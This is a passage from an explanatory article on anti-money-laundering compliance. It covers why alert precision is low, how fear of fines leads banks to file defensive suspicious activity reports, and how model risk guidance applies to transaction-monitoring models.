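# What financial regulators learned from supervising machine learning in anti-money-laundering compliance

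## How banks look for money laundering, and why success is hard to measure

Money laundering means disguising criminal money as lawful income, for example by passing off a drug dealer's cash as a restaurant's takings or a bribe as a consulting fee. Much of this money passes through a bank at some point, so governments require banks to know who their customers are, monitor their accounts, and report suspicions to the state. Meeting these requirements is called anti-money-laundering (AML) compliance. In the United States, the requirements come from the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress passed in 1970 and has extended several times. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that fiscal year, up from 4.3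 million in 2022.

No bank has the staff to read every payment, so software screens them first. Older software applies rules that people wrote, and many banks now add machine learning. Supervisors, the public authorities that examine banks and can sanction them, have to judge whether the software works. This is difficult because hardly anyone finds out which of its results were right.

### One payment, from the counter to the police

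When a furniture importer opens a business account, the bank checks who owns the company, asks what it sells and how much cash it expects to deposit, and uses the answers to assign a customer risk score. An importer with foreign suppliers and cash sales will usually score higher than a salaried teacher, so the bank will check it more closely.

Two months later the importer pays in $9,500 in cash on each of four days, then wires $37,000 to a company abroad. US banks must report cash transactions that add up to more than $10,000 in a day, whoever the customer is. The importer may have kept each deposit under that limit deliberately. Splitting cash this way is called structuring, and FinCEN counted it as a ground for suspicion in 1.25 million of the year's reports.

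Whether the bank notices depends on its transaction monitoring, the automated screening of account activity. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the US banking agencies agree on how to examine banks, gives a nearly identical example in its manual for examiners. In *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a bank discovers that its filter for structuring flags only daily cash above $10,000, so it misses the people it was meant to find. A better filter might flag customers whose deposits of around $3,000 reach a total of $30,000 within 15 days.

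If the filter produces an alert, an analyst opens the customer's file, compares the deposits with the business the importer said it would do, and searches public sources. Plenty of odd-looking activity is harmless. An inheritance or the sale of a house makes an account look strange for a day, and the importer may have held a clearance sale. If the analyst finds no good explanation, the case goes to a person or committee authorized to file a suspicious activity report.

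The legal threshold for reporting suspected money laundering is low. A bank must file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" something is wrong. It does not have to establish that a crime took place, which FFIEC guidance leaves to law enforcement. The bank normally has 30 days to file, counted from when its review finds the activity suspicious, not from when the software raises the alert. It may not tell the customer about a report or disclose whether one exists.

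The report then goes to the financial intelligence unit, the government body that collects and analyzes such reports. In the United States that is FinCEN, which makes its database available to investigators. They mostly use it to look up people and companies they already suspect. A tax investigator who suspects the importer, for example, can search for its name and find the bank's report. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025, most of them through systems that federal partners had connected to the data. Of the cases that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened that year, 88.6% had at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing connected with the main subject, but according to IRS figures only 11.7% began with such a filing.

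### Who supervises whom

In the United States, the Treasury secretary has delegated authority over the Bank Secrecy Act to FinCEN, which writes the AML rules and holds overall power to enforce them. The banking agencies carry out routine examinations: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and, for credit unions, the National Credit Union Administration. According to FinCEN's (2026) proposal to rewrite the rules, the law has long required each institution to have internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. Customer due diligence, which means checking who the customer is and what the account is for, was added later as a fifth requirement. Monitoring software is part of the internal controls, so the examiners who visit a bank also judge its models.

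The European Union separates these roles more. National supervisors, such as BaFin in Germany, examine the banks, while a national financial intelligence unit in each country receives the reports. The unit may sit inside a ministry or a police force, but the law requires it to decide independently what to analyze and whom to tell. Transparency International EU's *European Union legislative framework on Financial Intelligence Units (FIUs)* (2026) notes that banks must report suspicions whatever the sum involved, and that the unit must inform supervisors about the quantity and quality of each bank's reports.

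The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1620* (2024) created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), a new body in Frankfurt that sits above the national ones. AMLA (2025) announced that it would directly supervise 40 high-risk institutions or groups from 2028, using a risk assessment method it shares with national supervisors. National supervisors will still directly supervise most firms. AMLA will also help the intelligence units work together across borders, but it will not receive banks' reports.

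### A written rule and a learned model

The $10,000 cash reporting rule is simple enough that a clerk can apply it, and two banks with the same facts will reach the same answer. Because it requires no judgment about the customer, it produced about 167 million reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The rule is also public, so criminals know exactly what to avoid.

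Banks' own monitoring rules are more elaborate. A rule might combine the amount, the country and the type of customer, and apply a stricter limit to accounts with a high risk score. But a person still chose each condition and can say which one caused an alert.

With a learned model, people choose the data and the method, and the computer works out how to combine the facts. In one common design, the bank supplies thousands of old cases, each described by facts such as the number of cash deposits, the age of the account and the share of money that leaves within a day. Each case also has a label for whether the bank found it suspicious. The software adjusts its internal weights until its scores separate the two groups as well as they can, then scores new activity the same way. The importer's four deposits might count for little alone but for a lot when the account is new and the money goes abroad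 at once, even though nobody wrote a rule for that combination. The bank still has to choose the score above which an analyst reviews the activity.

Other systems use no labels and look for activity that differs from a customer's own past or from that of similar customers. The FFIEC manual includes such "intelligent" systems, with a warning that applies well beyond the older software it was written for. Its example is a shop that cashes checks, which should be withdrawing currency to pay its customers. If the shop has always deposited large amounts of currency instead, a system that compares the account only with its own history will find nothing unusual.

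The distinction also matters in regulation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the current US guidance on how banks should test and control their models, defines a model to exclude deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A plain cash threshold is therefore excluded, but the definition would ordinarily cover a statistical model that scores customers.

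### Why most alerts are false

The basic difficulty is that launderers are rare, and better software does not change that. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. Its system flags 80% of the launderers and only 2% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launder money | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Do not launder money | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
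| Total | 20,780 | 979,220 | 1,000,000 |

The system catches 800 of the 1,000 real cases, a recall of 80%. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 4% (800 of 20,780). The other 96% are false positives, and for each one an analyst has to establish that the customer did nothing wrong.

The general formula shows where the trouble comes from. Write *b* for the share of customers who launder money, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of innocent customers whom the system flags. Then

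precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Here *b* is 0.001, so the innocent outnumber the guilty by 999 to 1, and even a small *f* produces many more false positives than true ones. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 3.8% to 4.8%. Cutting *f* from 2% to 0.2%, with recall unchanged, would increase it to about 29%. That is why banks and software vendors put so much effort into reducing false positives.

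Overall accuracy is a useless measure here. The system in the table classifies 98% of customers correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would classify 99.9% correctly.

A bank can always reduce the number of alerts by raising the score that triggers one. In the example, a higher score would stop flagging many of the 19,980 innocent customers but would probably also miss some of the 800 launderers. FFIEC instructs examiners that the volume of alerts "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels," although it is tempting to choose a score that produces only as many alerts as the existing analysts can handle. The right score depends on how many launderers the bank would miss at each setting, and the table can include that number only because the example is invented.

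### Why the bank rarely learns the truth

A real bank sees only the bottom row of the table. It knows that it flagged 20,780 customers and did not flag 979,220. Its analysts then review the flagged customers and perhaps file reports on 1,500 of them, or 7%. That percentage measures how often analysts agreed with the software, though banks are apt to treat it as precision. Some of the 1,500 will be innocent, especially if the bank reports doubtful cases because it fears punishment for missing one.

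Recall is even harder to measure, because nobody reviews the customers the system didn't flag. Suppose the bank actually had 4,000 launderers and the system caught the same 800. Recall would be 20% instead of 80%, but the bank's records would look almost the same.

Other branches of banking have less of this problem. Lenders eventually learn which borrowers failed to repay, and customers usually report fraudulent charges on their cards. But a successful launderer has good reason to keep quiet, and often there is no victim who can see the account.

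The government could in principle fill part of the gap by telling banks what became of their reports, but for a long time it did not know. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely did not record how they used the reports or what difference they made to a case, so FinCEN could not give banks comprehensive feedback. Congress had already told the Department of Justice to supply yearly statistics, including how often reports contributed to arrests and convictions, but none of the agencies the department contacted provided them. The department has since acted on both of GAO's recommendations, and its second annual report contained more figures.

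Some outcomes are now public. FinCEN reported that in fiscal year 2025 the FBI arrested 5,957 people with a connection to Bank Secrecy Act reports, and that courts convicted 2,795. It also listed five FBI programs whose subjects appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports, less than half a percent of the number filed that year. That percentage doesn't measure the share of reports that are useful, because many other agencies use the database and a report can become useful years after it is filed. A connection to a report also doesn't show that the report helped.

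FinCEN also cites a survey in which 91% of users who query the data called it valuable. About 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN warns in a footnote that low response rates may limit the usefulness of the results. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that criticizes the whole system, accuses FinCEN of still withholding data that the law requires it to share. Even complete national totals would not help a bank much with its model, because the bank would need to know which of its own reports were right.

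European law goes somewhat further on feedback. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1640* (2024), most of which member states must apply by July 2027, financial intelligence units must give banks feedback at least once a year. They may address it to a whole category of banks and need not comment on each report. The feedback must cover at least the quality of the information, the timing, the description of the suspicion and the documents attached. A bank could therefore receive entirely positive feedback on a report about an innocent customer. Police and other authorities must tell the intelligence unit about the outcome of their investigations, but they may do so in aggregated form, and the required feedback to banks need not include these results.

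Banks do get some hints. A grand jury subpoena for a customer's records suggests an investigation, and the police sometimes ask a bank in writing to keep a suspect account open. But these signals cover few customers, mostly ones the authorities already had in view, and provide no reliable information about the other 979,000. A model trained on the bank's past decisions has the same gap. It can learn to reproduce what analysts found suspicious, including their blind spots, and will score well for doing so when tested against those decisions.

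In the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), the US banking agencies accepted that AML models might need different tests from other models, partly because of "the lack of information about realized outcomes." They also observed that most AML models put coverage ahead of efficiency. Coverage is the share of a bank's transactions, products and known laundering patterns that its monitoring examines. A bank can check coverage without knowing who is guilty, because an examiner can ask whether the software looks at wire transfers, or whether it would flag four deposits of $9,500. The agencies withdrew the statement in April 2026, when they replaced their guidance on models.

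The agencies allowed a bank to accept more alerts in exchange for greater coverage. In the worked example, a bank might double its alerts in the hope of finding another 50 launderers. Although it could count the hours spent on the extra reviews, it would have no reliable way to tell whether there were another 50 to find.

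## Why banks report too much

A bank must decide which suspicions to report even when it cannot find out which are right. If it fails to report a launderer, it may face a fine. If it reports an innocent customer, usually nobody finds out, because the report is confidential, and the authorities do not penalize banks for reports that lead nowhere. A compliance officer in doubt therefore has good reason to file. Filing reports of little value to avoid punishment for missing a case is called defensive reporting.

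Banks were reporting too much before the current generation of software. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, the economist Előd Takáts (2006) quotes a 2005 complaint from FinCEN that banks were coming to see filing more reports as the way to stay out of trouble, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious." He also mentions a well-publicized false report about former Senate majority leader Bob Dole.

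Excessive reporting creates needless paperwork and wrongs some customers. Takáts argued that past a certain point, extra reports also lead to fewer criminals being caught.

### How a higher fine can destroy information

In his model, a single transaction is either legal or laundering. The bank can pay to monitor it and receive a signal that is either high (suspicious) or low. The signal is right more often than not but never certain. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The authorities see only whether the bank filed a report, and they use that to decide how hard to investigate. They fine the bank if they uncover laundering it did not report, but never for reporting a legal transaction.

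The model depends on reports conveying only that a bank was suspicious, not how strongly. The bank knows how strong its suspicion was, but nobody can later reconstruct what its staff knew at the time.

Write *q* for the probability that a transaction is laundering, given that a report does or does not exist. The authorities choose an effort *I*, which is the probability that they discover the truth. A successful prosecution is worth *B* to society, and effort costs *kI*², so each further bit of certainty costs more than the last. Their best choice is

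*I* = *qB* / 2*k*.

In other words, they investigate in proportion to how likely the transaction is to be criminal. The bank, for its part, reports whenever the fine it can expect for silence is greater than the cost *c* of a report:

*q* × *I* × *F* > *c*,

where *F* is the fine and *q* is now the bank's own estimate after seeing its signal. As *F* rises, this condition first holds for high signals. If *F* keeps rising, it eventually holds for low signals too, and the bank reports everything. The authorities then know no more than if it had reported nothing.

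In a hypothetical set of 1,000 transactions, 100 are laundering (far more than in reality), and the bank has a signal that is right 90% of the time. The signal is high for 90 of the laundering transactions and 90 of the 900 legal ones. If the bank reports only these, it files 180 reports, and half of them are right. Of the other 820 transactions, 10 are laundering, or 1.2%.

When *B*/2*k* is 1, the authorities' effort equals the probability of laundering. They find out the truth about half of the 180 reported transactions and 1.2% of the rest, 100 in all, and catch 45 launderers. If the bank reports all 1,000, the authorities cannot tell them apart and find out the truth about 10% of them. That is also 100 transactions, but they catch only 10 launderers.

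Suppose monitoring costs the bank $10 a transaction and a report costs $100. The fine then has these effects:

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Launderers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about $3,100 | Does not monitor | 0 | 10 |
| About $25,500 to $672,000 | Reports high signals only | 180 | 45 |
| Above about $672,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 10 |

The upper limit is a fine of about $672,000, above which the bank gains by reporting even a transaction with a low signal. The chance that such a transaction is laundering and that the authorities find out is 1.2% of 1.2%, or about 1 in 6,700, and a report costs $100. Fines between $3,100 and $25,500 produce no stable outcome. When the bank monitors, the authorities trust its reports and hardly look at anything else, so the bank can safely stop monitoring. The authorities then look everywhere, which makes monitoring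 worthwhile again.

Takáts called the rise and fall of prosecutions an "information Laffer curve," after the curve on which raising a tax rate eventually reduces revenue. The table also shows why he advised governments to err toward low fines when unsure. The number of launderers caught is the same in the first and last rows, but in the last row the bank has paid for 1,000 useless reports.

### Lower fines and a fee for each report

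His first remedy was therefore to keep the fine within the middle range. He also suggested a safe harbor, a period in which a bank with a good reporting record would face no fines.

The fine for not reporting should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. If the value of a prosecution rose by half in the example, the authorities would investigate unreported transactions more often. Not reporting would then be riskier for the bank at any given fine, so it would start reporting everything at a fine of about $448,000 instead of $672,000. A government that responds to a terrorist attack with both more investigation and higher fines gives banks two reasons to report more. Takáts thought the United States had done this with the Patriot Act of 2001.

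His other remedy is to charge banks a fee for each report. Each report makes all the others a little less informative, and a bank that pays nothing for this has no reason to hold back. The fee matters most when reports are cheap. Suppose better software cuts the cost of a report in the example from $100 to $1. The bank would then report everything once the fine passed about $6,700, but it wouldn't monitor at all unless the fine reached about $9,300, so no fine would make it both monitor and report selectively. With a fee of $5 a report, fines from about $10,100 to $40,300 would do so again. Takáts proposed returning the money to the industry, since the fee is meant to change behavior, not to raise revenue. He warned in 2006, well before software could write the reports, that technology was likely to reduce the cost of reporting.

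It is still hard to recommend a fee based on this model. Nobody can measure how good a bank's signal is, so nobody knows what range of fees would work, and a fee set too high would discourage banks from reporting real suspicions.

US authorities formally fine banks for weak procedures, not for missing a particular case. Takáts acknowledged this but argued that in practice supervisors judge the procedures by the cases they missed. The industry has a different complaint. In 2018, *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given on behalf of banks, told the Senate Banking Committee that examiners do not know about a bank's successes with law enforcement, so they grade what they can count, including alerts and reports. If that is right, a bank has a reason to file more reports even if it never misses a case.

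### What the filing figures can and cannot prove

Takáts compared his model with US data from 1996, when suspicious activity reports began, to 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' filings grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The model predicts this pattern, but a shift in prosecutors' priorities would also produce it, and a few annual totals from one country can't distinguish the two explanations. Takáts presented his proposals as suggestions for debate because the evidence was scattered.

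All US filers together sent fewer than 700,000 reports in 2004 and 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025. FinCEN attributes 2.8 million of the 2025 reports to banks and other deposit-taking institutions. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), which also draws on FinCEN data, puts the total for calendar year 2025 at 4.1 million, 8% more than in 2024. The different 12-month periods can hardly explain a gap that large between the two totals, but both counts show a rise.

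Growth in the number of reports does not by itself prove that banks report too much. Much of the early increase came from the government extending the reporting duty to casinos and money transmitters. And 1.8 million of the 2025 reports concerned fraud, where the bank's suspicion is likely to be better founded because a victim has often complained.

The Bank Policy Institute's 2018 study, *Getting to Effectiveness*, collected 2017 figures from 19 US banks with assets from about $50 billion to over $500 billion. Together, the banks employed more than 14,000 people on AML compliance, at a cost of about $2.4 billion. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, roughly one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up with questions on a median of 4% of those reports. For the routine reports on large cash transactions,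 the average was 0.44%.

If the median held for every bank, the 16 million alerts would have led to about 26,000 inquiries, or one for every 600 alerts. The institute lobbies for large banks, which would like to file less, and only some of the 19 banks had records of follow-up. But its figures cover many actual filings, and no government source offered banks anything comparable.

Europol, the EU's police agency, published a similar figure in a 2017 study of reporting. According to TaxLive's *Europol report on anti money laundering framework*, financial intelligence units in the EU received almost a million reports in 2014, and authorities investigated only about 10% of them further. That share had barely changed since 2006, although the number of reports had kept increasing. Units in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands received more than 65% of the reports, so the EU-wide share depends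 heavily on how those two systems work.

A constant 10% does not fit well with the simplest version of the crying-wolf story. If the extra reports had all been worthless, and investigators had picked out the good ones, the percentage should have fallen. But it could have stayed constant because investigators chose badly, or because they opened more cases when they received more reports. Europol responded by asking banks for better data, according to *Europol urges action after record number of money laundering tip-offs*, a Reuters report in Hürriyet Daily News.

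The best evidence on how supervisory pressure affects reporting comes from Italy. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses detailed data on inspections and on the number and quality of each bank's reports. Its difference-in-differences design compares the change at inspected banks with the change at other banks over the same period, so that a nationwide rise in reporting does not count as an effect of inspection. Inspected banks went on to file more reports, especially when the authority followed up with some kind of intervention. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, contrary to the concern raised in the crying-wolf literature.

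This result is consistent with Takáts, whose model also has a range in which more pressure improves reporting. These banks were probably in that range, and a large fine might have had a different effect from an inspection. The result is evidence against assuming that any increase in pressure produces only noise.

### Why a report without a follow-up may still be useful

A bank learns that an investigator has used its report only when someone contacts it. Its figures omit an investigator who finds the report in FinCEN's database and needs only the customer's address and the names of two business partners. They also omit one who finds the report six years later. In the United Kingdom's National Crime Agency's *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) Annual Report 2017* (2017), the chair of the committee overseeing the system says that some reports allow an immediate arrest, while others provide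 "intelligence useful in the future."

Investigators also use reports in bulk. In fiscal year 2025, law enforcement agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions for FinCEN's awards. The investigators on those cases had reviewed 16,172 reports from 1,414 institutions, an average of about 437 reports per case. Award nominees are not typical cases, but they show how a report can help without being the one that "led to" an outcome.

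GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies. More than 72% of the agencies' personnel had used Bank Secrecy Act reports between 2015 and 2018. Those who used them in investigations most often found them relevant for identifying new subjects or expanding an existing case. More recently, the IRS said its criminal investigators had searched the data in 94% of their cases. At the FBI, the share of active investigations linked to a report in fiscal year 2025 ranged from 15% for international terrorism to 48% for organized drug crime.

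Whether over-reporting does harm therefore depends largely on how people use the reports. Takáts treats reports as a way to tell the authorities whom to investigate, and they lose that value if banks file them on everyone. An investigator who already has a suspect can look that person up in the database, and extra entries do not make it less useful for this purpose. The IRS figures suggest that the second use is much more common, since only 11.7% of its new cases began with a filing.

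Critics draw a different conclusion from the same figures. Anthony (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, argues that if reports mostly help after someone is already under suspicion, investigators could get the information with a warrant instead. His figure of 275 is weak because it covers one agency, rests on an estimate of how many cases that agency opened, and appears to include only cases that began with a suspicious activity report. The same method gives about 308 investigations when it includes every kind of filing.

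His argument about warrants is better. An investigator has to know which bank to serve with a warrant, and the database helps with that, but the United States already has another way to find out. Under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, agencies can ask thousands of institutions at once whether they hold accounts for someone the agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering. In fiscal year 2025, agencies made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. These requests could not replace the record of what a bank found odd at the time, but they weaken the case for collecting millions of reports merely to locate accounts.

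### Attempts to reduce low-value filing

Officials have been trying to calm banks for two decades. Takáts describes how in 2005 the Justice Department centralized decisions to prosecute banks under the Bank Secrecy Act, after a criminal case against AmSouth Bank had alarmed the industry. The OCC let an internal memo leak to show that it had no zero-tolerance policy, but filings kept rising.

In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking agencies made a more direct attempt by publishing *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). In three of its four answers, the agencies tell banks that they do not have to do something many of them were doing.

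A bank need not report a customer merely because cash deposits come close to the $10,000 reporting threshold. It must have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the cash report, a practice called structuring. The furniture importer's four deposits of $9,500 might still justify a report, especially since it wired the money abroad at once, but a café's regular Monday deposit of $9,000 would not on that fact alone. In the 2018 survey, structuring accounted for 18% of alerts at banks that recorded the type of alert.

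Another answer deals with repeat reports. In October 2000 FinCEN suggested, as a "general rule of thumb," that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. The agencies wrote that people came to read this as a duty to carry out a separate review of every reported customer. These reviews became routine across the industry, and the practice lasted for a quarter of a century. No law required them, and a bank may rely on its ordinary monitoring instead.

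Under the answer on paperwork, a bank does not have to document a decision *not* to file, and if it chooses to, a short statement is usually enough. Takáts's model assumes that filing a report costs a bank more than not filing. But a bank that believes an examiner will demand a careful explanation for each case it closed may find the report easier to write than the explanation. The extra cost of filing, which is supposed to restrain over-reporting, is then zero or negative. Shortening the explanation makes filing relatively more expensive, somewhat as a fee on reports would, but without charging banks.

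The potential size of the effect is difficult to estimate. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) estimated that each report takes 21.41 hours of work, compared with the half hour to three hours that Takáts took from FinCEN. But the institute divided the total hours of the relevant staff by the number of reports they filed, so its figure includes work on alerts that never became reports and does not measure how much time a bank saves by filing one fewer report.

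John Hurley, the Treasury's under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, said when the answers came out that reports should help law enforcement instead of "overwhelming the system with noise" (FinCEN, 2025). But the agencies also said the answers changed no legal requirement, and a bank that files too much still risks nothing. In a June 2026 letter, members of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked FinCEN to write the answers into its final rule on AML programs and to clarify which reports it does not need. They also complained that current enforcement directs resources into "liability mitigation" (quoted in Orrick, 2026).

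Court (2026), testifying to the House for the Bank Policy Institute, proposed changing the form so that banks could mark reports related to national priorities. Takáts's result depends on the assumption that banks can convey only suspicion in a report, and the mark would let them convey more. This would work only as long as worried banks did not mark every report.

Many politicians prefer the simpler measure of raising the dollar thresholds. In January 2026 a House committee voted 30 to 24 for a bill that would raise the threshold for cash reports from $10,000 to $30,000 and some thresholds for suspicious activity reports from $5,000 to $10,000 (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers in July that the Treasury might raise the thresholds itself (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). By September, Treasury Secretary Scott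 Bessent was also considering taking into account how long a bank had known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). FinCEN has also dropped a six-year-old plan to lower the threshold for collecting information on cross-border transfers (Law360, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*).

Higher thresholds would mostly reduce cash reports. FinCEN calculated for GAO's 2020 study that doubling both limits would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21%. A 21% cut to the 2025 total would mean about a million fewer suspicious activity reports, equal to roughly six years of growth at the recent pace. Law enforcement agencies told GAO that they would lose useful intelligence. A threshold also filters reports by amount rather than strength of suspicion, so it would remove a well-founded report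 about $8,000 but leave a defensive one about $80,000. Banks would still have the same reasons to file defensive reports above the threshold.

FinCEN's 2026 proposal on AML programs comes closer to Takáts's first remedy, since it would generally reserve major action for "significant or systemic" failures. But the proposal also emphasizes useful results, and Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain’t Exactly Clear* (2026) points out that a bank can control how well it monitors and reports, but not whether the police ever use what it sends.

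### What a learned model picks up from defensive reports

If fear shaped a bank's past reports, a model trained on them will reproduce the fear along with the analysts' expertise.

In the worked example, suppose that a fine against a rival frightens the bank into reporting 320 of its 820 low-signal transactions, picked at random, as well as the 180 high-signal ones. About 94 of the 500 reports would concern launderers, roughly four more than before. A model that reproduced all 500 decisions would have perfect precision and recall against the bank's records, but its precision against the truth would be 19%, compared with 50% for the bank's reports before the fine. The bank's test results would show neither the drop in precision nor the additional launderers caught.

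When analysts are in doubt, they report the customers they would find hardest to defend leaving out, such as a business that handles a lot of cash or makes transfers to a country that examiners ask about. This makes things worse because random errors would partly cancel out in training, whereas the software learns to treat a consistent habit as a sign of crime.

Repeat reports distort the data in another way. Under the timetable that grew out of FinCEN's suggestion, a bank could file about three reports a year on a customer whose suspicious behavior continued. If the bank treats each report as a separate training example, someone it has reported for five years counts 15 times and a newly discovered launderer counts once. The model then becomes good at recognizing customers the bank already knows about.

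Banks can reduce these effects by choosing or weighting their training cases differently, but only if they know which reports were defensive. The records seldom show this, because an analyst who files out of caution still writes that the activity was suspicious. So after the October 2025 answers, analysts may stop reporting customers merely for depositing $9,000 in cash long before a model trained on the previous ten years of reports stops flagging them.

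## How rules for financial models were applied to AML systems, 2011 to 2021

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) set out who should check a US bank's models, and how. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve letter that accompanied it. A bank needs such checks to notice, for example, that a model is still flagging $9,000 deposits after supervisors have told banks to stop reporting them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced it in 2026.

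The two agencies had mainly financial uses in mind, and gave examples such as approving loans, valuing assets and working out how much capital a bank needs. But they defined a model broadly, as any "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates.

Software that gives the furniture importer's account a risk score of 83 out of 100 clearly fits that definition. A rule that flags cash deposits totaling $30,000 within 15 days is harder to classify. It only adds up deposits and compares the total with a threshold, but whoever chose $30,000 and 15 days made an assumption about how launderers behave. The American Bankers Association (2021) argued that such rules are not models, because an alert does not estimate or predict anything.

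If a system counted as a model, the bank had to expose it to "effective challenge," meaning criticism from informed people with no stake in the answer. According to the guidance, this depends on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. A validator should not report to the person who built the model, and must be able to get the model changed. Competence is particularly hard to ensure in AML because validators tend to be experts on models and not on money laundering, as the Bank Policy Institute (2021) pointed out. Some banks make sure the reviewer has an AML qualification.

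### Three tests, and how they fit a monitoring system

Evaluating **conceptual soundness** means examining a model's design, data and assumptions, starting before the bank uses it. For the importer, a validator would check that the software receives the wire transfer and the cash deposits from every branch, and that it links all four deposits to the same customer. This part of the guidance suits AML systems well because, if one branch's deposits never reach the software, the only symptom is an absence of alerts.

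The validator can also make small changes to the inputs to see whether the output jumps. This reveals little about a fixed rule that produces an alert at $30,000 but not at $29,999, because the threshold is already known. A learned model might react strongly to a trivial change that nobody expected to matter.

**Ongoing monitoring** means checking that the model still works as intended while the bank uses it. Staff verify the data and the code, compare the model with alternatives, and study how often users override it. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that a high rate of overrides is often a sign that the model needs revision. This test is hard to apply to AML alerts because launderers are rare, so even a good system produces mostly false positives. In the 2018 survey of 19 large banks, analysts closed about 24 of every 25 alerts without filing a report. If each closed alert counted as an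 override, that rate would suggest that the banks' systems needed revision, even if they were working well.

It is also hard to test a monitoring system by comparing it with another. A bank could run a second system beside the first, but where the two disagreed, the bank would have to decide which was "more right," in the words of the Bank Policy Institute. It also can't easily compare its decisions with those of other banks, because suspicious activity reports are confidential.

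**Outcomes analysis** compares a model's outputs with what happened. The guidance illustrates it with trading losses. Suppose a model estimates that a trading desk will lose more than $5 million on only one day in 100. Over 250 trading days, losses that large should occur two or three times. If they occur 15 times, the bank knows within a year that the model is wrong.

A bank cannot count launderers in this way, because it rarely learns who they were. Banks therefore used substitutes, such as counting the alerts that led to reports, or looking for rules that never produced an alert or whose alerts analysts always dismissed. Banks can use these checks to find useless rules, but not to find launderers the system missed.

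Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that lacked the data to validate a model before using it was supposed to record this, tell the people who relied on the model, and compensate with other controls. AML departments were in much the same position, and examiners could have started from this provision.

### Looking just above and just below the line

A bank comes closest to doing outcomes analysis on its own when it tests whether an alert threshold is in the right place. Staff change the threshold in a separate test environment, generate the alerts it would have produced, and have analysts review them, as described in Protiviti's *Tuning Suspicious Transaction Monitoring Scenarios*. They sample above the threshold to see whether the alerts are worth reviewing, and below it to look for suspicious activity that the rule misses.

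In this invented example, the rule produces an alert when a customer's cash deposits reach $30,000 within 15 days:

| Cash deposited in 15 days | Cases | Cases reviewed | Worth reporting | Estimate for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 to $35,000 (alerts) | 800 | 800 | 40 (5%) | 40 |
| $25,000 to $30,000 (no alerts) | 1,500 | 300 | 12 (4%) | 60 |
| $20,000 to $25,000 (no alerts) | 4,000 | 400 | 1 (0.25%) | 10 |

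Cases just below the threshold are nearly as suspicious as those just above it, so the threshold is too high. Lowering it to $25,000 would add 1,500 alerts and about 60 reports, or one report for every 25 alerts, the same rate as in the 2018 survey. Lowering it further to $20,000 would add another 4,000 alerts but only about 10 more reports.

The estimate of 10 is imprecise because one case in a sample of 400 is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with anything from almost none to about 50 in the whole band. The bank would have to review a much larger sample to be sure that $25,000 was low enough.

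The method also depends on analysts recognizing laundering, and it searches only near the alert thresholds. A launderer who pays $400 into each of ten accounts may be far below every threshold. Sampling at random from all unflagged customers would cover such cases, but it would take much more work. In the earlier example of a bank with a million customers, 200 of the 979,220 unflagged customers were launderers. Analysts would have to review about 4,900 customers to come across one launderer, and they might not recognize that one.

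Sampling can be awkward for a bank even when it works. If an analyst decides that a sampled customer looks suspicious, the bank has to report that customer and now has written proof that its monitoring missed them.

### New York makes it law

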